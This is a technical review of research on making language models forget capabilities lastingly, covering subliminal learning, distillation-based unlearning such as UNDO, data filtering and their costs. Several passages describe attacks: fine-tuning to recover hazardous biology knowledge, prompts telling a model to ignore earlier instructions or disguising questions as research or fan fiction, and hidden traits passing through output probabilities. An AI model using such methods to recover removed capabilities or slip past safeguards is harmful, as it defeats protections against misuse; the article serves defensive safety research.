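Alex Cloud, who also worked on the unlearning study, and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on those numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference did not transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

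A smaller experiment from the same work used a handwritten-digit classifier. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) repeats it with a network that has ten outputs for the digits and some auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on random noise. It never sees a digit in training, yet it classifies digits well above chance.

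The mathematics explains why the starting weights matter here. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to match them with a squared-error loss, its first step points along

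JᵀJΔ

and the inner product of this step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The first step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at a right angle to that direction, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so its step has no such tie to Δ.

This argument covers only the first small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in the digit experiment, the alignment stays weak but positive throughout training and helps cause the transfer. Madl measured the cosine between the student's first step and Δ before training the student. This cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the eventual transfer.

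For unlearning, the theory suggests the easy precaution of drawing the student's random weights with a new seed, since reusing the original model's seed would give the student the same starting point.

### Whether the shared-start condition has held

The requirement that teacher and student share a starting point has held for the digit classifier but not for language models in general. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still argues that a shared start is required. On its account, the teacher behaves much like a random network when it produces the data, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the trait from the changes in the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the effects were weaker across models but did not disappear completely. It describes a trait as a direction added to the model's activations,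 and adding such a direction improved predictions most reliably on text from the model it came from.

In the most thorough test, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo gave small language models a favourite animal and trained student models on number sequences they wrote. Teacher and student could differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Models that others had released as having different starting weights turned out to share them, so the team retrained two models so that the starting weights really differed. A student counted as a success if it was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. The table shows the results for 160-million-parameter Pythia models.

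| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Every row is well above chance, so the teacher and student do not need the same starting weights for the preference to pass between them. Sharing them does help a lot when the student learns from sampled text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, pairs with different starting weights passed on the preference about as well as pairs from the same model. Across larger models and other model families, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

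*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the effect would reach a fresh network. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices, whereas distillation into a fresh network trains all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained every weight.

### What passes between different networks

Much of what passes between different networks may be carried by explicit signals, such as the probabilities of words that name the trait. Tang and colleagues removed animals from the text but at first left animal names in the probabilities that students learned to match. Words related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they did for the unmodified model. Transfer fell sharply when the team dropped animal names from the loss. Some transfer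 remained between two copies of the same model, but almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million parameters.

This fits an explanation in which a trait can reach the student by two routes. Any student can learn from what the teacher's probabilities reveal, and a student with the same starting weights can also pick up traces that have no visible connection with the trait. Dubiński and colleagues give an example of such traces. They taught a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no text on the internet could contain. They then distilled the model into a copy of its base model, using word lists and answers to ordinary requests, after removing digits and task-related words from both the text and the teacher's probabilities. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs,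 compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student trained on sampled text instead of probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variation.

That result matters for unlearning because it concerns a capability and not just a preference, but the teacher and student shared a base model. When the same researchers tried to pass on the ability to count letters, a student from the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8%, while one from a different base scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control. The student from the different base learned only from sampled text. Nobody seems to have tested whether a network with different starting weights can pick up an unrelated capability from the teacher's output probabilities, which is the case closest to Unlearn-and-Distill.

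A fresh network also differs from all these students in having no pretraining. Tang and colleagues used a teacher's probabilities to try to teach preferences to models saved at different points in pretraining. Students saved after 2,000 of 143,000 steps acquired almost nothing, even from fully trained teachers, and the ability to acquire a preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A fresh network should therefore acquire almost no preferences at first. But Unlearn-and-Distill trains it for as long as the original model was trained, so it could start acquiring them early in the run.

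An unlearned teacher also leaks less. The teachers in these experiments readily show their trait when asked, and only the training data omits it, whereas a well-unlearned teacher does not show the capability even on the text it was meant to forget. In the best cases, Lee and colleagues' language students relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, which suggests that little of a well-suppressed capability gets through. Subliminal learning therefore weakens their general claim that hidden traits transfer only when teacher and student share a starting point, but it does not overturn the unlearning result.

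### How harmless text can reveal a fact

Addie Foote, one of the study's main authors, gives an example of leakage that needs no subtle signal. A company has a public data centre in one city and a secret one in another, here called Dublin and Oslo, and the developer wants the model to forget the one in Oslo. The developer removes every sentence that mentions Oslo from the distillation text but keeps the harmless sentence "The company's data centre is in Dublin."

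At the word before the city name, the teacher gives a probability to every city. The figures below are invented and use 100 other cities, each with a probability of 0.0001.

| Next word | Original model as teacher | Partly unlearned teacher | Thoroughly unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.9899 |
| Oslo | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Each other city | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

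Suppose the student gives Oslo a probability of 0.0001, like any other city. Training on the sentence itself would lower Oslo's logit slightly, because the target would be one for Dublin and zero for Oslo. Training on the original model's probabilities instead gives Oslo's logit an upward push of 0.44 − 0.0001, almost the largest of any city's. Oslo alone adds 0.44 × ln(4,400), or about 3.7, to the divergence. Training continues until the student also gives Oslo a probability near 0.44, so the student learns a fact that no sentence in its training text states.

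Access to the teacher's probabilities makes distillation efficient, but it also lets the student learn answers that never appear in the text, so a filter on the text can't catch them. If the teacher had generated the sentences, Oslo would have appeared in about 44% of them, and the filter could have caught those.

Unlearning changes the teacher's probabilities. With the thoroughly unlearned teacher, the push on Oslo is zero. The partly unlearned teacher almost always answers Dublin, so it would pass a test that checks only its top answer. But it still rates Oslo 200 times as likely as any city besides Dublin, and a student that matches it will learn that preference. To check a teacher for leakage, a developer has to look at its low-ranked answers on harmless text as well as its scores on the forget set.

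Deleting the word "Oslo" from the loss wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Madl removed a company or brand name from the distillation loss, and the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. A language model computes each token's logit by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so related tokens have overlapping vectors, and training that raises the logits of words related to the name also raises the name's own logit. Editing the name's vector to remove this overlap sharply reduced the leak, but random edits of the same size did not. The leak did not depend on shared starting weights, so a fresh student could develop it once it has learned which words are related.

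### The TinyStories result

Lee's team saw leakage in a preliminary experiment with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another small model. The second model was still vulnerable to relearning attacks. The team says that training a model only on the stories without trees would have avoided this.

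In a related test, they left the teacher's knowledge alone and removed the unwanted stories from the distillation text. The student still performed well on the unwanted stories. The same approach worked better with English and Korean. The team gave no figures for any of these tests, so the results show that leakage happens but not how much.

Foote attributes this to the similar contexts of stories with and without trees. A child in a story might climb something, pick an apple or look for a bird's nest. A teacher that avoids the word "tree" can still give high probabilities to "branch" and "leaves" at such points, and a student can learn most of what it needs for a story about trees from those probabilities. Korean is rarely a likely continuation of English text, so a teacher's outputs on English reveal little Korean even if its ability in Korean is intact.

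The weak result for RMU on arithmetic may have a similar cause, since word problems about marbles look alike whether they require addition or multiplication. Hazardous knowledge is probably closer to these cases than to Korean. Ordinary and dangerous virology share most of their vocabulary, so the teacher's predictions can leak hazardous knowledge at many points in a harmless sentence about a virus.

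### Is an unlearned teacher just a filter?

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote an earlier study of whether unlearning removes information from weights, questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs in substance from filtering. He describes an RMU model as behaving like a classifier that produces noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise acts like the original model. Its student learns noise on some texts and the original's predictions on the others. A developer could get the same result by training a small classifier on the same labelled examples to mark harmful tokens, then either skipping those tokens or using noise as their training target.

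The objection also applies to leakage, because if the RMU model matches the original on everything it doesn't recognise as harmful, it will leak whatever the original leaks. In the data-centre example, it would still give Oslo a probability of 0.44 in the harmless sentence. Roger was only about 60% confident of being right.

Foote replied that an unlearned model probably also differs from the original on harmless text, and that these small differences matter. In the example, these differences would be the drop from 0.44 to 0.0001. Lee added that a developer can observe what an unlearned model does and correct it before distilling, whereas filtering requires guessing which data produce a capability. Roger answered that checking whether a classifier catches the right text would be about as informative. Foote said the team had run no experiment on the central disagreement.

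RMU's design supports Roger's description, because its retain loss penalises changes to activations on ordinary text. The study's results give it less support, because RMU also raised the loss on English, so those teachers did not simply reproduce the original model on harmless text. But the higher loss could come from general damage, and it doesn't show whether the changes removed any trace of Korean. Roger's description also fits RMU better than GradDiff or MaxEnt, which act on outputs. Roger made no firm claim about how those methods work inside the network.

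One experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would start with an original model and an unlearned version of it, then train four groups of fresh students on the same text with different targets:

- the unlearned model's probabilities throughout
- noise on tokens where a classifier detects harm, and the original model's probabilities elsewhere
- the original model's probabilities, with the harmful tokens skipped
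- the probabilities of an oracle

All the students would then face the same relearning attack. If those trained with noise and a classifier relearned as slowly as those trained on the unlearned model, Roger would be right. If they relearned faster, the unlearned model's small differences on harmless text would be helping its students resist relearning. Comparing noise with skipping would show whether training a student on wrong answers protects it better than only withholding the right ones. Glarou and Jaggi's results with medical text suggest that it does, since raising a model's loss on the removed documents protected it much better than leaving them out.

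The choice of task would matter more than the choice of model. With Korean and English, all the methods would probably work, because a classifier can separate the languages almost perfectly and English text contains little information about Korean. With TinyStories, or arithmetic problems written as stories, the teacher could leak the hidden capability.

### Methods that distil into the old weights

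Several other methods use distillation and report robust unlearning. However, their students start from the original model's weights, so they lack the fresh initialization that explains the slow relearning in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions. For each token in a text to be forgotten, the method subtracts a fixed amount γ from that token's logit, applies the softmax, and trains the model to match the result. If the token in the text is Canberra, and the model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then subtracting 3 from Canberra's logit changes the targets to about 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Training on these targets makes Sydney, a wrong answer, the most likely output. The ratio between Sydney and Melbourne stays at two to one because the method edits only the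 logit of the token in the text.

Dong and colleagues use "robust" to mean that training is stable. Unlike GradDiff, UNDIAL trains towards a fixed target, so it converges. It also stays stable across different settings, larger forget sets and repeated requests to forget. On a model with 125 million parameters, using γ = 10 reduced a measure of how much memorised text the model reproduces, from 0.202 to 0.019, while average accuracy on language tests barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.9%. These properties are useful to a company that handles privacy requests, but none of them concerns an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

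*DUET* addresses prompt-based attacks. Its student is the original model without the teacher's added instruction, and it is trained to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at only the first token of each answer. This is enough to replace the start of an answer with the start of a refusal, but the model can learn to do this with little change to its knowledge of the books.

The prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the student's score for overlap with the correct answers only from 6.0 to 7.3 out of 100. The original model scored 40. The researchers had more success when they presented questions as academic research or as help with fan fiction, extracting the forgotten information in 35.6% of attempts. If rewording a question brings the answer back that often, the knowledge is still in the weights.

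*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* is the only one of these methods with a reported relearning attack. It aims to make a model forget what certain people look like but remember facts about them. Distillation protects the wanted knowledge, because the original model teaches the student on the images it should still recognise. To make the student forget, the method raises the loss on the unwanted images and deletes neurons that respond strongly to them. Training changes only the parts of the network that process images.

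Under the relearning attack, the model's accuracy on the forgotten images rose by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 and 8.3 points for two rival methods. Deleting neurons destroys part of the old structure, which may explain some of this resistance. That would fit Lee's view that lasting removal requires damaging the weights. But the researchers did not compare the attack's results with and without the deletion, or against a model that had never seen the faces.

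| Method | Student's starting weights | What its robustness tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Original model | Longer training, different settings, more data to forget |
| DUET | Original model | Prompts that countermand or disguise |
| Visual knowledge distillation | Original model, with some neurons deleted | Fine-tuning on part of the forget data |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Random | Fine-tuning at several learning rates, compared with an oracle |

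Resistance to prompts may matter most for a model that stays behind a company's interface. Once the weights are public, though, an attacker can fine-tune them, and neither UNDIAL's stable training nor DUET's resistance to prompts shows how long the forgetting would last under fine-tuning.

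## How much computing does lasting forgetting cost?

In experiments so far, making a model's forgetting last has required a large fraction of the computing needed to train the model. Ordinary unlearning takes a few hundred training steps at most, but fine-tuning soon undoes it. A fresh student's forgetting lasts longer, but the student needs about as many steps as the original model did. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using a damaged copy of the unlearned model as the student. The more they damaged the copy, the longer its forgetting lasted and the more training it needed. A developer who has yet to train the model can filter the training data instead, which adds less than 1% to the computing. Researchers claim that several methods from 2026 achieve lasting forgetting with no more computing than a short fine-tuning run, but few of these methods have been tested against a strong attack.

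### How UNDO works

The method is called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, and has three steps:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as MaxEnt, to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. The developer copies the teacher and damages every weight in the copy. The damaged copy is the student.
3. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the capabilities to keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

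A formula sets the damage in the second step:

damaged weight = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the weight after unlearning, and N is a random starting weight drawn using Xavier initialisation, a standard method that sets the spread of starting weights based on the size of the layer. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the amount of damage, and β to set the size of the noise.

If a weight is 0.8 and the random draw is 0.5, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. Nearly all of the new value comes from the old weight, shrunk to 40% of its size. The weight would stay at 0.8 if α were 0, and would become 0.5, the random draw itself, if α and β were both 1. The student would then be a fresh network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

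In the made-up two-weight network, which had learned to triple numbers and then to output zero, unlearning left a = 0 and b = 2.83, and the attacker's first push on a was about 8.5. Shrinking the weights with α = 0.6 and no noise reduces b to 1.13 and the first push to 3.4. This removes 60% of the attacker's head start, but the push is still far larger than the 0.03 in a fresh network. The example suggests that resistance should grow gradually with α.

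### What the damage bought

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on their Korean and arithmetic tasks with MaxEnt teachers, values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, and β fixed at 0.1. They ran each setting with five random seeds and summarised the results in two ratios:

robustness = (P of UNDO − P of unlearning alone) / (P of filtering − P of unlearning alone)

compute = training steps for UNDO / training steps for filtering

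P is the model's performance on the forgotten capability after a relearning attack, and "filtering" refers to the oracle. If an attack raises multiplication accuracy to 80% in an unlearned model, 50% in the oracle and 65% in the UNDO model, the robustness ratio is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.5. A ratio of zero means that the damage and repair added no robustness beyond that of unlearning alone, and a ratio of one means that the UNDO model is as robust as the oracle.

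In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement. In arithmetic, robustness rose more steeply at first, though the gains became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the students needed about 35% of the pretraining data to recover for language and about 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute.

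The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. In the language experiment, noise levels (β) between 0.05 and 0.5 usually worked at least as well as β = 1. Damaging the model in a single round led to faster distillation than using several smaller rounds, for the same gain in robustness, though the team did not test this thoroughly.

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO at α = 0.6 on these two tasks with other methods designed to resist relearning (sharpness-aware minimisation, RepNoise and UNDIAL). UNDO kept the best balance between forgetting and retaining after attacks of both 40 and 500 steps. Some of the other methods started with a good balance but lost much of it as the attack grew longer.

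### Why 80% of the steps can cost as much as retraining

The compute ratio counts training steps, and a step of distillation costs more than a step of ordinary training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, estimate the cost of training with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Distillation adds about two per teacher parameter for each token, because the teacher has to make predictions too. If teacher and student are the same size, the total is about 8 × one network's parameters × tokens, a third more than ordinary training.

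If every step covers the same amount of text, 60% to 80% of the steps therefore takes 80% to 107% of the computing. UNDO at full strength would then save at most a fifth of the computing needed to retrain on filtered data, and might save none. Its main advantage would be that it needs few labels. How much computing a teacher adds depends on the set-up. O'Brien and colleagues' runs used about 8.3 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed some values to save memory. A teacher would add about a quarter to that.

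### The test on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a model they had not trained themselves, Google's Gemma-2-2B, to remove its hazardous biology and cybersecurity capabilities. They suspected that the WMDP benchmark's forget and retain texts differ in so many superficial ways that a model can learn to tell them apart while its hazardous knowledge stays intact. So they had a Gemini model turn both sets of texts into questions and answers, then used these to make Gemma unlearn with MaxEnt or RMU.

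They then shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25, with no noise) and distilled on 300 million tokens. They had no access to Google's pretraining data, so they used a mixture of educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. The attacks varied the training data, the length of the texts and the learning rate. In some, the attacker first shrank the weights by 5%, which made RepNoise much easier to undo.

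UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about five percentage points on average. Sharpness-aware minimisation and RepNoise offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability without any distillation, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had on the small tasks.

The likely reason is that the model never recovered from the damage, and heavier damage made this much worse:

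| α | Share of each weight kept | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 100% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 25% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so at α = 0.25 the model had lost a fifth of its margin over guessing. At α = 0.6, the setting that worked so well for Korean and arithmetic, it scored no better than guessing.

By this formula, the repair took about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for 2 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, with 3.6 × 10¹⁸ for the student and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the teacher. Gemma's pretraining on 2 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²² operations, 5,000 times as many, not counting any teacher. Lee and colleagues report that a run took about seven hours on one H200 chip, which fits the estimate at a plausible speed of 190 trillion operations a second.

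If repairing Gemma at α = 0.6 took the same share of its pretraining data as it did for the small models, it would require 400 to 700 billion tokens. At the speed of the actual runs, that is roughly 9,000 to 16,000 hours on one chip, or three to five days on a cluster of 128. An AI company could easily afford this, but the researchers could not, so they tested Gemma only with light damage and a very short repair. The full method remains untested at this size.

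The share itself may not carry over to more heavily trained models. Gemma was pretrained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while the language model in the small experiment was trained on 20 and the arithmetic model on a third of a token. A heavily trained model might regain its abilities with a smaller share of its original data. It might also have finer abilities that return only slowly, and a drop in those may not show up on MMLU.

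### Is half the robustness worth 30% of the computing?

Fabien Roger, who also questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs from filtering, called the results for UNDO underwhelming. He pointed out that UNDO needs around 30% of the compute of training from scratch to reach even half the robustness of filtering, which he described as "brutally expensive". One might have hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the compute used for pretraining. If the 30% refers to training steps, as in the study's own ratio, adding the teacher's compute raises the figure to about 40%.

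Addie Foote replied that the percentages are better for comparing levels of damage than for predicting how much computing a company would need, since large laboratories probably have faster ways to distil. The team had expected distillation to take much less training than it did. They guessed that this was partly because they had not softened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature above one, since softening may speed up learning. They also suggested that their original models were undertrained, which makes the computing needed for any distillation look large by comparison.

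Bruce Lee replied that no earlier method had let a developer choose a point between low-compute unlearning and full retraining, and that UNDO needs very few labels, though filtering with a classifier also needs few. Roger also doubted that many developers would want the middle of that range. Running UNDO with half the compute of full retraining saves little compared with distilling into a fresh network, is riskier, and gives less robustness.

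However, Roger came to see one use for a lower-compute version. A developer planning a full distillation could first run UNDO with about 10% of the compute to check whether the unlearned teacher is good enough. This seems sensible, because the teacher's quality limits what any student can gain, and a failed full run would waste far more compute.

### When the company was going to distil anyway

If a company already plans to distil the model, the only extra computing is for the unlearning, which on Gemma took 90 steps on batches of 40 short texts, or about a million tokens. That is negligible next to any distillation run, though a poor teacher could still make the student worse at everything else.

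Distillation itself takes a lot of computing. Google originally trained Gemma-2-2B, a small student, by distillation on 2 trillion tokens, and Mistral used 1 to 3 trillion for its Ministral 3 models. The teacher's predictions add to the computing, since teachers are usually bigger than their students. For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student, predictions from the 24-billion-parameter teacher raise the computing per token by 57%. Even with those predictions included, training the student would take only 4% to 13% of the computing needed to train an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model on the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3 used. With a teacher ten times the student's size, the teacher would account for more than three quarters of the computing, unless the company stored its predictions and used them for several students.

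Mistral's figures are low partly because its students were pruned copies of the parent rather than fresh networks. A pruned student is a damaged copy that distillation repairs, so it is more like the student in UNDO than the one in Unlearn-and-Distill. If the parent were unlearned first, whether the forgetting lasted in a pruned student would depend on how much of the hidden capability pruning destroys, which nobody seems to have measured. The kind of commercial distillation that uses the least compute may therefore protect less than any other kind.

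Timing also limits how much computing companies can save. They typically distil before the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. If they find a dangerous capability after those stages, they would have to unlearn it, distil again and repeat the later training.

### Filtering before training

For a developer who has not yet trained the model, filtering the training data takes much less computing than any of this. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some of them on data filtered to remove texts related to biological weapons. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant papers. It then runs a small classifier on only the flagged documents, fewer than 10% of the total, to select which to discard. This keeps the amount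 of computing low.

Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. Using the classifier on only the last 50 billion tokens, and the word list alone on the rest, reduced this to 0.61%. About half of the full filter's operations went into writing synthetic examples to train the classifier. That number does not grow with the model, so filtering should take a smaller share of the computing in larger training runs.

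The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, nearly 40 times as much text as Lee and colleagues used to attack their Korean models. The filtered models resisted throughout, while earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. When an attacker both fine-tuned the models and supplied the relevant passages, all the defences failed.

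The figures below compare the approximate computing each option needs, as a share of the computing for one ordinary training run. The distillation figures assume that the teacher is the same size as the student and that every step covers the same amount of text.

| Option | Computing beyond the original plan |
|---|---|
| Filtering, before the model is trained | Under 1% |
| Ordinary unlearning of a finished model | Far below 1% |
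| UNDO at α = 0.6 | 27% to 47% |
| UNDO at the oracle's level of robustness | 80% to 107% |
| Filtering and retraining a finished model | About 101% |
| Unlearn-and-Distill with no distillation planned | About 133% |

Unlearn-and-Distill takes more computing than retraining on filtered data. It makes sense if a company was going to distil anyway, lacks a filter it trusts, or wants to check and correct the model's behaviour before starting the long distillation run.

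### Why the filtered models did worse in a retest

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reported an attack that the filtered models could not withstand for long. They fine-tuned a range of protected models on 1,020 questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested them on another 255. They counted the steps until a model answered more than 60% correctly, up to a limit of 510. The table gives their results at the two highest learning rates.

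| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Steps to 60%, rate 0.00001 | Steps to 60%, rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| Protected with TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | Not reached (48% after 510) | 126 |

The filtered model was still slower to relearn at these rates than the models made with the other earlier methods. But 126 steps of six questions each is only 756 questions, less than one pass through the attacker's small set. O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance to 10,000 steps.

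Rosati and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in several ways that may account for it. The most important is probably the training material. O'Brien and colleagues' attacker trained on biology papers and had to pick up facts from them, while the attacker in the retest trained on questions from the same benchmark as the test, in the same format and often on closely related points.

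Many of those questions can also be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For their main results they therefore left out the 405 easy questions, or asked the model to rate each answer without seeing the others. The retest appears to have used the ordinary questions. The filtered model gets about 35% of the harder questions right, so if fine-tuning taught it every shortcut and no biology, its overall score would rise from about 40% to 55%, most of the way to the 60% threshold.

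The filtered model's final score in the retest was 62%, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scores only 53% on the full benchmark without any attack. The attack must therefore have taught the filtered model something besides the material that the filter removed, and test-taking skill is a likely candidate.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' own experiments weakens this explanation. They trained a filtered model on almost 100,000 general multiple-choice questions, and its score on the harder biology questions rose by only two points, so general practice with the format evidently does little. But they did not report the effect on the easy questions, and general practice does not teach a model the quirks of this benchmark.

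The learning rate may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues attacked at 0.00002, which is between the rate at which the filtered model resisted the attack in the retest and the rate at which it failed. The retest also stopped as soon as a model passed 60% on 255 questions, where chance can easily move a score by three points. The retest reports that the unfiltered version of the same model learns effectively only at rates of 0.00001 and above, but not how quickly it learns, so part of the filtered model's slowness could come from the underlying model rather than the filter.

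The retest is still relevant, since a real attacker may well write questions and answers instead of collecting papers. But the two results measure different things. The filtered models resisted a large amount of raw text but failed against a small amount of material that closely matched the test.

### Training a model so that part of it can be deleted

*Beyond Data Filtering*, which also gave figures on filter errors, proposes building removal into training. Its method, selective gradient masking, develops an earlier idea called gradient routing. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted capability. When the model trains on a text about that capability, the method blocks changes to the other weights, so the model stores what it learns in the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

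This avoids a second training run and gives the developer the model both with and without the capability. The main drawback, as Lee notes in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, is that the developer must decide before training what they might want to remove. Filtering has the same drawback, and neither method can help with a model that already exists. Rosati and colleagues left the method out of their retest because no model trained with it was publicly available, so its resistance cannot be compared directly with that of the filtered models.

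### Cheaper methods and the attacks they faced

Other researchers still hope to make an existing model forget lastingly with a short fine-tuning run. Their results are hard to compare because they test against very different attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protective step called BECON to an unlearning method that trains a model away from its original answers. BECON made a large difference in a test with a very small attack. After the attack fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on 60 examples, the model answered 36% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly with BECON and 63% without it, which is about what it scores before any unlearning.

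Unlearning that withstands a short relearning attack can fail under a slightly longer one. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports on a model that had unlearned deceptive answers and received extra training to resist relearning them. After an attacker fine-tuned it on 10 examples, it gave deceptive answers only 2% to 3% of the time, but after 25 examples it did so 88% of the time.

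Two studies run longer attacks. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the attacker makes 100 passes over 80% of the material to be forgotten, and the test uses the remaining 20%. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the test has about 29, and each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. *RepSelect* (2026) runs its attack for 10 passes on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, at a learning rate chosen so that recovery levels off within that time. It also tests an attacker who knows how the defence works and tailors the fine-tuning to it. This attack was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, which is mildly reassuring, although a better-designed one might do more.

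A badly chosen attack can make any unlearning method look robust. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) attacked a set of unlearned models with five different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Three of the five did not work as attacks. With the simplest, no model recovered any of the forgotten knowledge, and with another, every model lost its general abilities. The choice of optimiser made more difference than the learning rate. An attacker with some of the forgotten examples also recovered far more than one with only related material.

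*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that, on three models, the methods that scored best before a relearning attack allowed the most forgotten knowledge to return after it, which is a reason not to choose a method by those scores alone. One method had severely damaged Zephyr's general ability, and the attack partly repaired it, raising general accuracy from 26% to 55%. The return of forgotten knowledge in that case therefore doesn't show that the method had hidden it especially badly.

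Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, resists fine-tuning in a different way and takes almost no computing. It greatly enlarges the strongest effects of a few weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. But fine-tuning at any useful learning rate then makes the weights change uncontrollably. Protecting ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters takes under 15 seconds. When SpecDef was applied to an unlearned Llama model with strong enough settings, every attack ruined the model within a few dozen steps.

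But SpecDef removes no knowledge, and it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. An attacker who recognises the extra layers could merge them with the layers they cancel. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can undo any defence of this kind by adding layers, and that the resources required grow in proportion to the size of the model. In their test on a small model, the attacker needed four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the strength of the defence.

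### Is cheap and lasting unlearning impossible?

Lee suspects in the essay that no method can make a finished model forget for good with little compute, at least until researchers can build sparse models they fully understand. The compute required should grow in proportion to how much of the network's structure has to change.

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this claim but is only a weak test of it. No low-compute method has withstood an attack as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and every earlier method failed at some learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' retest. But the filtered model also failed, even though it had never seen most of the relevant texts, so failing that attack doesn't prove that a method left the capability in the weights. To show that, a study would have to compare each unlearned model with an oracle, as Lee and colleagues did for UNDO.

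UNDO's results give the essay mixed support. On language, robustness grew about in proportion to the computing used, as the essay would predict. In arithmetic, the first part of the computing added more than a proportional share of the robustness. Both results come from a crude kind of damage that shrinks every weight alike, including those that have nothing to do with the unwanted capability, so much of the computing goes to repairing abilities the developer wanted to keep.

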